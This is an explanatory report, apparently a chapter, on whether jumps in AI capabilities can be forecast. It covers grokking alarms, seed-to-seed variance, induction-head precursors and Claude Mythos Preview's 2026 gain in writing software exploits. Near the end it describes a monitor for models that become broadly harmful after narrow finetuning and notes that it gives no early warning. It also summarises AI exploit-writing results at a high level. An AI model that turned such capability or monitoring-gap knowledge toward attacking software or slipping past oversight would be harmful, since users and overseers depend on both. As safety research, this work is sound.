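*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracks whether a network's updates become concentrated in a few directions, using the gap between two numbers that describe how the updates are spread out. Unlike the studies above, it includes many runs that did not grok. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and by a comparable amount in only one of the 24 that did not. However, these figures compare values from early in training with values from after the jump, so they show that the measure can identify grokking afterwards, but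 not that it can predict it.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) comes closer to a real alarm, with two measures that peak before the jump. One, the commutator, measures how much the product of two of the network's weight matrices changes when you reverse their order. A monitor can calculate this without knowing how the network solves the task. But it can recognise a peak only after the measure has started to fall, which uses up some of the lead time. It could also mistake a temporary dip for the end of the rise.

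The timing of the jump can be unclear. In one run from that study, at a high learning rate, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, but it then crossed that cut-off more than 80 times and didn't stay above it until step 11,900. An alarm at step 5,000 would be 4,100 steps late by the first date and 6,900 steps early by the second. Anyone testing these measures therefore has to define both the jump and the rule for raising an alarm before looking at the results. Such tests are needed, since *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which scores alarms on grokking runs, reports that its own spectral indicator failed when the researchers tried to confirm it.

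## Identical training runs with different random seeds

Lin and Wang trained the same network 1,000 times with different seeds, and only 177 runs learned parity matching in the time allowed. A developer who trains one large model sees only one result from a similar set of possible runs. Even if average performance improves smoothly with scale, that one result can be hard to predict.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much such runs differ at many model sizes. They later retitled the paper *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Its main claim is that a jump can come from a gradual change in how often training succeeds. The team trained small transformers on two tasks:

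- Counting. Given 5 and 9, the network must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is then tested on 60.
- Addition. The network writes the digits of a sum in reverse order, with labels that show which digits belong together. It trains on numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test uses 40.

The team used 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition. For addition, they varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of *attention heads* per layer, each from one to 12. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the network draws on at each position.

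### Two clusters of runs

At many sizes, the addition runs formed two clusters, one with very low accuracy and the other with very high. As the networks grew, more runs landed in the high cluster, so average accuracy and the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right both rose fairly gradually. But the most common result changed from failure to success at one particular size. A researcher who trains one network per size will usually get something close to the most common result, and so will tend to see a jump.

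The same task can also produce very different scaling curves. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumps sharply, while the curve for seed 205 is close to a straight line. Neither seed is special, because the same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, which makes each curve a series of separate draws.

The share of successful runs doesn't always change gradually, though. One-layer networks, whatever their width, counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but all 250 failed at the longer length. A forecaster who had only those networks would have had no trend to extend, yet about three-quarters of the two-layer networks succeeded. On addition, successful runs also appeared suddenly, when the team went from two layers to three or from one head per layer to two. Zhao and colleagues think these points mark the minimum capacity the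 task requires.

As the counting networks got wider, the share that succeeded (accuracy above 50%) fell over part of the range and then rose again. The successful networks kept getting better throughout, so a forecaster who looked only at them would have expected steady improvement and missed the drop in the success rate.

### A continuous score for the worst mistake

Exact match can create a jump by itself, as the mirage paper showed, so Zhao and colleagues also tried a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. They avoided the average loss because rare mistakes barely raise it. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens, and a network gives the correct token a probability of 99.9% at 59 positions and 1% at the other. The network will almost certainly get the answer wrong, but its average loss is only about 0.08, while its largest loss is 4.6.

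If exact match alone had produced the clusters, the runs should have merged into one group under this score. Two groups remained clearly visible on addition. The failed runs on counting spread out more but still formed a broad bump.

The team also plotted the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token, and again found two groups. This is weaker evidence than the clusters in loss, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so runs that differ a lot can have values close together near either limit. Loss has no upper limit, so it doesn't compress the differences between failed runs like this. The clusters in loss are a good reason to think that scoring doesn't fully explain these jumps.

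### When Pythia models learn to repeat

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same randomness in language models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In their repetition task, the model sees a string that runs from 1 to 9, then the same string without its last token, and must predict the 9. They dated the ability to the first checkpoint at which 9 was the most likely next token.

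At the smaller sizes, models trained with some seeds learned the task, while others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, models trained with all ten seeds learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different points in training.

The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Neither the p^k formula nor exact-match scoring can explain the rise, because the answer is a single token and its probability is a continuous score. The rise could still be gradual within those 1,000 steps, during which the model trains on about 2 billion tokens.

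To find the cause, the team copied part of the later checkpoint into the earlier one:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's *attention pattern*, which shows how much each token draws on each earlier token.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but forced one head at a time to use its later pattern.
3. They picked the 16 heads for which this raised the correct token's probability most, and forced all of them at once.

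This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints without changing any of the earlier checkpoint's weights. One of the heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to find the token to copy, and the model needed both. The earlier checkpoint was therefore mostly ready for the task but lacked the right attention patterns. This is strong evidence about the cause, but it can't serve as an early warning, because the patterns come from a model that already has the ability. It also doesn't settle whether a simpler precursor could reveal each seed's timing.

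In experiments on artificial tasks, networks with more attention heads learned attention patterns faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently. If so, and each head had a 5% chance of finding it during training, a model with 8 heads would find it in 34% of runs and one with 32 heads in 81%. The probability would rise smoothly with the number of heads, even though each run either finds the pattern or doesn't.

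However, their dates come from a single prompt per task, and the same model can learn to copy one string much later than another. When the team compared several strings in the 410-million-parameter models, they included only the seven of ten models that could copy all of them. So even at that size, success wasn't quite as universal as the main result suggests.

### Forecasting an average and forecasting one run

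Suppose that 2 of 10 runs succeed at one model size and 6 of 10 at the next, and that each run scores close to either 0% or 100%. The average score rises from about 20% to about 60%, but no single run scores near either average. Even a forecaster who knows that each run at the larger size has a 60% chance of success can do no better than predict success, and she will be wrong 40% of the time.

If the true probabilities are 20% and 60%, a developer who trains one model at each size could see any of four outcomes.

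| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | How it looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails | Succeeds | 48% | A sudden jump |
| Fails | Fails | 32% | No ability at either size |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 12% | An ability that doesn't depend on this change in size |
| Succeeds | Fails | 8% | An ability that gets worse with scale |

At best, the developer could forecast the probability of success, and even that takes many runs. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true probability from about 3% to 56%, and six in ten with one from about 26% to 88%. Researchers can afford hundreds of runs only for very small models. *SPICE* (2026), which trains models with 134 and 551 million parameters, uses one seed per configuration, citing the cost of repeated runs.

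A developer can test a large model directly once it is trained, but learns much less about other models of the same size. One success shows that such models can learn the skill, but not how reliably they do. One failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only a probability above 95% that a training run produces the skill. Further tests of the failed model don't change this, because they all come from the same training run. So if one model lacks a dangerous ability, another with the same design, data and compute might still have it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* warns in its plain-language summary against judging what a given size can do from a single model.

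### Whether size makes success certain

Several results suggest that as models grow, the random seed no longer determines whether they learn a task. All ten of the larger Pythia models learned the repetition task. On the counting task, smaller networks had a cluster of failed runs, but the largest networks did not.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models closer to those people use. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they instead took two Qwen2.5 models, gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They repeated this with 20 seeds and tested the resulting models on MMLU. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters. Models in one cluster hadn't learned to answer with a valid option and scored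 near zero, while those in the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored above 25%. The smaller model also scored above 25% on every seed when questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, so training on more questions had the same effect as adding parameters.

Ten successful runs out of ten are consistent with a true success probability as low as 74%, and 20 out of 20 with one as low as 86%. On addition, some runs failed even at the largest sizes.

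*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training, while smaller models' predictions never did. Predictions were less reliably similar for rare tokens than for common ones, which suggests that increasing model size reduces the differences between seeds more slowly for things that seldom appear in the training text.

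None of this helps much in predicting a new ability. A model with 410 million parameters is well past the size at which repetition becomes learnable, so it is almost certain to learn it. A forecaster who worries about new capabilities cares about those that the next model is only just large enough to learn, and the small experiments found that the random seed mattered most for these. Larger models may move the uncertainty to harder skills. Nobody has tested this on frontier models, but it fits the results better than the idea that scale eliminates randomness.

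### Whether broad benchmarks average the luck away

Suppose a test covers 100 unrelated skills equally, and a model has a 50% chance of learning each. Its score will usually fall between 40% and 60%, because good and bad luck on individual skills mostly cancel out. If every question depends on the same skill, the score will be near 0% or 100%, however many questions there are.

Ordinary benchmarks often behave like the first test. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a short passage, the models averaged 70%, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.1 percentage points. On HumanEval, they averaged 12%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

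Pretraining loss averages over even more skills, and in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), its standard deviation across seeds was only about 0.008 for models with 300 million parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model had benchmark averages between 54.0% and 54.5%. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), however, accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, although HellaSwag accuracy was again relatively stable.

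A steady average can also hide differences between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models of the same five sizes on standard benchmarks, with ten seeds per size. At each size, accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unstable runs at 410 million parameters. But models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team could use statistics of the weights to predict which large runs would do badly, but only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

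Even a large test like MMLU can be unreliable. It has about 14,000 questions, but in the Qwen experiment a model that couldn't answer in the right format failed nearly all of them. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained were still at chance on MMLU when training stopped at 210 billion tokens, so their similar scores don't show how a jump varies between seeds. A separate 13-billion-parameter model did jump at about 800 billion tokens, including on a continuous score. The team trained that model only once, so they couldn't tell whether another seed would have jumped at the same point.

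Repeating a run of that size through the jump would be a much better test than the small experiments. Baherwani and colleagues caution that they studied elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues hope that others will check for the two clusters in language models trained from scratch. The Pythia runs partly provide that check for repetition, but the evidence here includes no comparable set of runs for an ability such as writing working software.

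## Copying repeated text: an early-warning signal put to the test

Nanda and colleagues could build their progress measures for modular addition only after a network had learned the task. The ability to copy repeated text should be easier to anticipate, because researchers have known since 2022 which parts of a transformer do the copying, and one of those parts tends to form before the ability appears. Anyone starting a new training run can watch for that part from the first step.

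*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described two attention heads that work together. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. The model splits "Dursley" into several tokens, starting with "D".

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* copies information about each token into the token after it. The earlier "D" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
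2. In a later layer, an *induction head* uses that information to find the "D" that followed the earlier "Mrs".
3. The induction head then raises the probability of "D" as the next token.

This copying works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, but it can also mislead the model. Once the heads had formed, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage about the Dursleys.

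Induction heads formed abruptly in models of many sizes, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The team measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This difference, a continuous score, rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

Models with one layer never formed induction heads, which need the output of an earlier layer. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each head could use information about the previous token directly, one-layer models formed induction heads and deeper models formed them sooner. This is a good reason to expect that tracking the previous-token head would help predict when induction heads form.

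### A date from the training settings

A developer would most like to know the date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, came close to this. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (the number of passages per update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per passage), and recorded when induction heads formed. With B for batch size and C for context size, the number of updates was roughly

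574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. For 512 such passages, it gives about 780, although the model has read nearly nine times as much text by then. Model size made no significant difference, and the team found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

The predicted and observed amounts of text had a correlation of 0.986. But the team fitted the formula's constants to those same runs, so these predictions weren't forecasts of new runs. Two extra seeds at each of six settings gave similar formation times.

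Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether the heads form, using artificial text in which they controlled the repetition. In the training text for one set of models, 10% of positions held a token that had already appeared in the passage. Heads formed when the repeated token had the same continuation as before at least 30% of the time, but not when it did 10% or 20% of the time. A developer could measure both rates in the training text without training a model.

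For this one ability, then, a forecaster can predict a good deal from the settings alone. But the formula gives the same date for any two runs with the same settings, so it can't be used to predict differences between them.

### Thirty runs with the same settings

In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tried to forecast when copying would emerge in each individual training run. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They trained on an artificial language whose passages often repeat themselves.

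Another 15 runs could not develop the ability, because ten trained on the same language without the repetition and five used models with only one layer. Such runs are rare in this field.

Howe dated the ability to the point where a model predicted repeated text at least 2 nats better than new text at two evaluations in a row. The alarm went off when at least one head in the first layer scored 0.10 or higher for attending to the previous token.

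The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms went off in almost exactly the order in which the ability appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training needed to reach the ability.

Howe compared this with an alarm that goes off when training loss falls below a fixed value, chosen in hindsight to work best. This alarm's rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and at least one alarm came 25 steps late. The loss was falling because the model was already learning to copy.

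Rank correlation can't separate these two alarms because it depends only on order. An alarm that went off exactly 1,000 steps *after* the ability appeared, in every run, would have a perfect rank correlation of 1. Howe had planned to compare the alarms by correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake.

Lead time can also mislead, because an alarm can give early warning without measuring anything in the network. A timer set to step 4,650 would have given at least 1,000 steps of warning in all 30 of these runs, but it would also have gone off in every blocked run that lasted that long. The previous-token alarm went off in none of the 15 blocked runs, so it was responding to something in the network.

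The alarm also narrows down when the ability will appear. Howe forecast that it would appear 975 steps after the alarm, and used the forecast's errors on the first 15 seeds to set an interval meant to contain the true date 90% of the time. The interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the ability appeared within it in all of the other 15 seeds. Without the alarm, someone who knew the earlier runs could have narrowed the timing only to a range of about 1,750 steps.

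Howe acknowledges that those 15 seeds weren't a blind test, and therefore fixed the whole rule in advance and applied it once to new runs. The interval contained the true date in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. None of the six new blocked runs set off the alarm.

### A language that sets off false alarms

The previous-token head had been absent from the blocked runs, though Howe had expected it to form there and cause false alarms. In that language, a model can predict new text from the current token alone, so attending to the previous token helps only with copying.

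Howe then designed a language in which the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one. A previous-token head is useful there even if nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400.

An alarm that required both a high previous-token score and a small early improvement at copying, at the same evaluation, did much better. Howe had specified this combination before training the networks. It raised no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs, and in the 10 runs that learned to copy it went off in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early improvement wasn't reliable by itself either, since it briefly set off false alarms in 2 of 10 runs.

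The combined alarm may work for different reasons in the two languages. In the original language, Howe found that early improvement at copying did not predict timing (rank correlation −0.03). In the new language, it probably determined when the alarm went off, because the previous-token head forms early there for separate reasons. The alarm's good record in two languages is therefore weaker evidence that it would work in a third than it seems.

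Across the whole project, the appropriate alarm stayed off in all 33 blocked runs. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, which is above the 5% ceiling that the preprint sets for choosing alarms. Howe nevertheless calls the rate certified.

### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The 975-step forecast held for a new network width and a new language, but it failed when Howe changed the optimisation settings. The gap between the alarm and the ability grew by a factor of 2.27 when he halved the learning rate and 2.35 when he halved the batch size. A forecast interval ending 1,125 steps after the alarm would have closed long before the ability appeared.

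Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm went off at a fairly constant fraction of the steps needed to reach the ability, with a median of 84.3% and a range from 74% to 90%. This suggests predicting when the ability will appear by multiplying the alarm step by about 1.19 instead of adding 975 steps. Howe then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tested it on five runs at a new learning rate. The ability appeared within the interval in all five.

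The new rule covers more settings but is much less precise. If the alarm goes off at step 5,500, the two rules give these intervals:

| Rule | Earliest step | Latest step | Width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed delay | 6,325 | 6,625 | 300 steps |
| Proportion | 6,105 | 7,480 | 1,375 steps |

The proportional interval is nearly as wide as the full range of dates in the original 30 runs. A narrower interval might have been enough, since the gain came between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm step in all five test runs. But five runs at one learning rate are too few to rely on, and Howe has no tested explanation for why the fraction should be constant.

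The same experiment gives reason to be cautious about the formula based on batch and context size. If the proportional rule holds, halving the batch roughly doubled the number of updates these networks needed, whereas the formula implies an increase of only about 29%. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which matters here.

### Grokking runs with altered training

Howe had developed these tests on 466 grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and others on recognising handwritten digits. In many of them, changes to the training had altered how long the model took to generalise, by a factor of up to about 100.

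On the digit runs with ordinary training, an alarm fitted to several measurements of the network gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, and no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then tested alarms fitted only to ordinary runs on the runs with altered training. The median lead of an alarm based on the overall size of the weights fell to zero, and the alarm based on several measurements also failed.

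Both alarms failed because they relied on the size of the network's weights. In ordinary training, weight size is a good guide to whether a network is about to generalise, and using it reduces false alarms. The altered training held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise, so the alarms did not go off in time. A developer who tunes an alarm on one training method and then changes the method could lose the warning in the same way.

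A simpler measure of what the network had learned, which left out the size of the weights, kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms. Howe got the best compromise by combining this measure with a range of weight sizes taken from earlier experiments on the mechanism, not fitted to the alarm data. This version kept a median lead of 12,400 steps and missed no runs.

On the arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep false alarms under the 5% ceiling. Some blocked networks had learned much of the relevant structure and showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising. The spectral indicator that failed confirmation had at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it mostly detected the altered training and went off in new runs that never generalised.

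### Judging other alarms

Anyone who claims to have an early warning should therefore report how long before the event it comes and how often it gives a false alarm. If the warning predicts a date, they should give an interval around that date and check how often such intervals contain the true date. They should then test the warning on new settings without changing any of the thresholds.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) had already reported lead time and false alarms together in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, so Howe's claim that no earlier work had scored alarms as forecasts is true only of the full set of tests. They tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the right answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a simple linear rule to how those probabilities changed over short stretches of training. The alarm went off when the rule fitted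 poorly compared with the run's own baseline.

They tested the alarm on 5 modular-addition runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

| Misfit needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times the baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times the baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

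The alarm went off in nearly every run, so its lead of 1,774 steps is less impressive than it looks beside Howe's 975. Under the middle rule, which the team had chosen in advance, only 4 of 10 alarms were correct. The 95% interval for that rule's median lead ran from 142 to 2,426 steps, and on a different set of seeds it detected none of the grokking runs. Wang and colleagues report these results and don't claim to have a general early-warning system.

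A monitor can also be very accurate and still give no early warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after finetuning on narrow material, such as bad medical advice. Their monitor measures how far a model's internal activity has moved along seven directions, including honesty and power-seeking. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones.

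But the monitor's median lead was zero. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the model crossed the 6% line in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4. A laboratory relying on it to stop training before the model became harmful would usually be too late. The monitor is still useful because it takes fewer resources than questioning the model at every checkpoint, and Nghiem and colleagues propose using it to decide when to run those fuller tests.

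Lead times in other papers have often been tested even less. *Feature Lottery?* (2026), which tracks how image models form concepts, warns that its lead times come from one seed per condition and thresholds chosen after the fact.

### Larger models and other kinds of copying

Howe also looked for the previous-token head in public language models. In the Pythia models, the head had clearly formed after about 1.07 billion training tokens, when copying was still almost absent. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the models copied very well. The head also formed before copying in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

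These results support the order of events but don't test the forecast. The older OLMo model had formed the head by 8 billion tokens and could copy by 12 billion, while the newer one had formed it by 1 billion and could copy by 21 billion. These checkpoints are too far apart to show how long the warning would have been. Howe adds that public models offer only one run per configuration. The PolyPythias models do include ten seeds per size, but their checkpoints around this point in training are also too far apart to compare when these events happened in each seed.

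The order also depends on what a monitor counts. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed attention heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In the older OLMo model, three induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, but the model didn't have 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. Howe's alarm needs only one previous-token head, so this doesn't contradict Howe, but a monitor that waited for 30 would have gone off far too late.

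Xu also found that the heads doing the copying change during training. Of all the heads that were induction heads either when the ability first formed or in the finished model, only about a third were induction heads at both points. A monitor therefore has to check every head at every evaluation, not just the heads that mattered in a finished model.

Linking induction heads to a particular task is harder. In Howe's tests, the Pythia models could copy random text after less than 1% of their training. But Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models learned to complete a repeated string of digits at very different times depending on the seed, and some small ones never learned to do it.

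Training loss wouldn't have distinguished the seeds, because models of the same size had similar losses, as the team's summary, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), points out. The previous-token alarm would have been right about induction heads in general but would have given little idea of when a particular model would complete this string.

Howe's forecasts are the most carefully tested described so far for individual training runs, but they come from one person's preprint, and nobody appears to have published a replication or critique. Howe trained the networks on a single consumer graphics card and recorded the predictions in a public code repository rather than with a third party. Across seeds, the slowest run took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest.

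The networks had two layers, and copying was the only language ability tested. Howe points out that most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor. A laboratory that trains one frontier model also has no blocked runs to compare it with. The preprint recommends making such runs by removing the training data that an ability depends on. Removing repetition was enough to block copying, but it is much less clear what a laboratory would have to remove to produce an otherwise normal model that can't learn to attack software.

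## Software exploits in 2026: from two successes to 181

To attack software, someone has to find a *vulnerability*, a flaw that can be abused, and then write an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to take control of the program. In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on 6 March that the model had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. When the team asked it to exploit the bugs it had found, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

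On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had produced 181 working Firefox exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. Anthropic kept the model from general release, largely because of its skill at such tasks, and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work.

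### Whether the two tests match

Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts produced the 181 successes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the test as 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. If the successes came from those trials, as seems very likely, the success rate was 72%.

The two tests were similar but not identical. In March, the team asked Opus 4.6 to write an exploit for each vulnerability. In April, the model received all the crashes with a suggested starting point, and could switch to whichever bug looked most promising. Both tests left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage from such exploits, so neither shows that a model could attack the browser people actually use.

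The freedom to switch matters because almost every successful trial relied on the same two bugs, whatever its starting point. Suppose each of those bugs belonged to just one group of crashes. A model that could always exploit those two bugs, and no others, would succeed in all 250 trials if it could switch, but in only 10 if it had to stay with its starting point. The score therefore depends much more on whether a model can exploit the easiest bugs than on how many it can exploit. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. That is a fourfold gain in the number of bugs, compared with a gain of about 90-fold in successful trials.

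The change of test can't explain the whole gain, though. Anthropic also gave Opus 4.6 the April version, and Mythos Preview did far better than Opus. Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Anthropic removed the two favourite bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another model from early 2026, did better without them. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet could recognise the two bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly when those two were removed. An evaluator who tested Sonnet only with the two bugs included would have underestimated its ability.

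### Signs before April

Two successes are much more informative than none because they gave Anthropic a measurable pass rate. If Opus 4.6 made 300 attempts, its true success rate was probably between 0.1% and 2.4%. But Anthropic reported only one model that occasionally succeeded, and finding a trend requires a series of models like the one behind OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast.

Anthropic also measured partial success. It regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control of the program at tier 5. In roughly 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

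Results still jumped at the top of the scale even when measured with a finer score. The two older models had almost the same results, so a forecaster had no upward trend to extend. The drop from about 100 crashes at tier 2 to one at tier 3 would, if anything, have suggested that tier 5 was far off.

Vulnerability discovery is another candidate for a progress measure, because an attacker needs a bug before writing an exploit. On CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities from short descriptions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Someone who had forecast the 83% would still have needed to know how that score relates to success at writing exploits, and nobody had published that relationship.

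AI models may not have become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites public evidence that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the defensive project, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, a code library that developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding bugs and that the clear advance was in exploiting them.

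In March, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that, given the rate of progress, the gap between finding and exploiting bugs was unlikely to last "very long". They were right within about a month, but their article gave no date or success rate. Anthropic's staff had also been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, ten days before the article appeared. The team may already have known something about the new model, so their prediction is weak evidence that the earlier trends were enough to predict the jump.

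### General capability and the dispute over the trend

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so an index of general capability might have helped predict it to some extent.

Anthropic adapted such an index from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plotted the scores of its own leading models over time, fitted one straight line before a chosen break point and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the index had risen by 10 points a year and then by 20, the ratio would be 2.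 Anthropic tried three break points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

Anyone who extended the earlier line would therefore have expected a weaker model, but it's unclear how much weaker. Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, and Anthropic acknowledges that choosing different benchmarks could change the result. The company attributes the faster rise to advances by its human researchers. As with AlphaGo, nobody could have seen those advances in past scores, because they hadn't been made yet.

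Signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before making an early version widely available to staff. But Anthropic describes those signs as evidence of general capability, and doesn't mention any that pointed to exploits.

Epoch AI measured cyber skills separately, by combining about 15 benchmarks that mostly test exploitation. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. An early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to GPT-5.5, which means much of the lead appeared between two versions of the same model. The index also includes two benchmarks released after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so nobody could have calculated the same trend in March.

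Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, thought Mythos Preview was not far off trend. His view conflicts with Anthropic's account of a faster rise in general capability, although the error bars are wide enough that the departure from trend could be small. It conflicts with Epoch AI's account only if his claim also covers cyber skills. Three months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, would arguably count as close to the trend, but seven months would not. Marcus's view is plausible for general capability but hard to defend for writing exploits.

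General capability can stay on trend while performance on one test jumps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzle games, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, the foundation measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Epoch's overall index rose at about its earlier rate, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, and Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14. A forecaster could have predicted the index quite accurately without foreseeing the 62-point rise in the puzzle score.

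### Grading the steps of an exploit

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on two new benchmarks from academic researchers, with very different scoring rules.

ExploitBench grades intermediate steps. It divides the writing of an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers and uses software to check each one. The test covers 41 vulnerabilities, all now fixed, in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. All the models could trigger the bugs, but only models since Opus 4.6 got any further. Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41. No other model gained full control in the standard runs, though one gained it on two with additional software from its developer.

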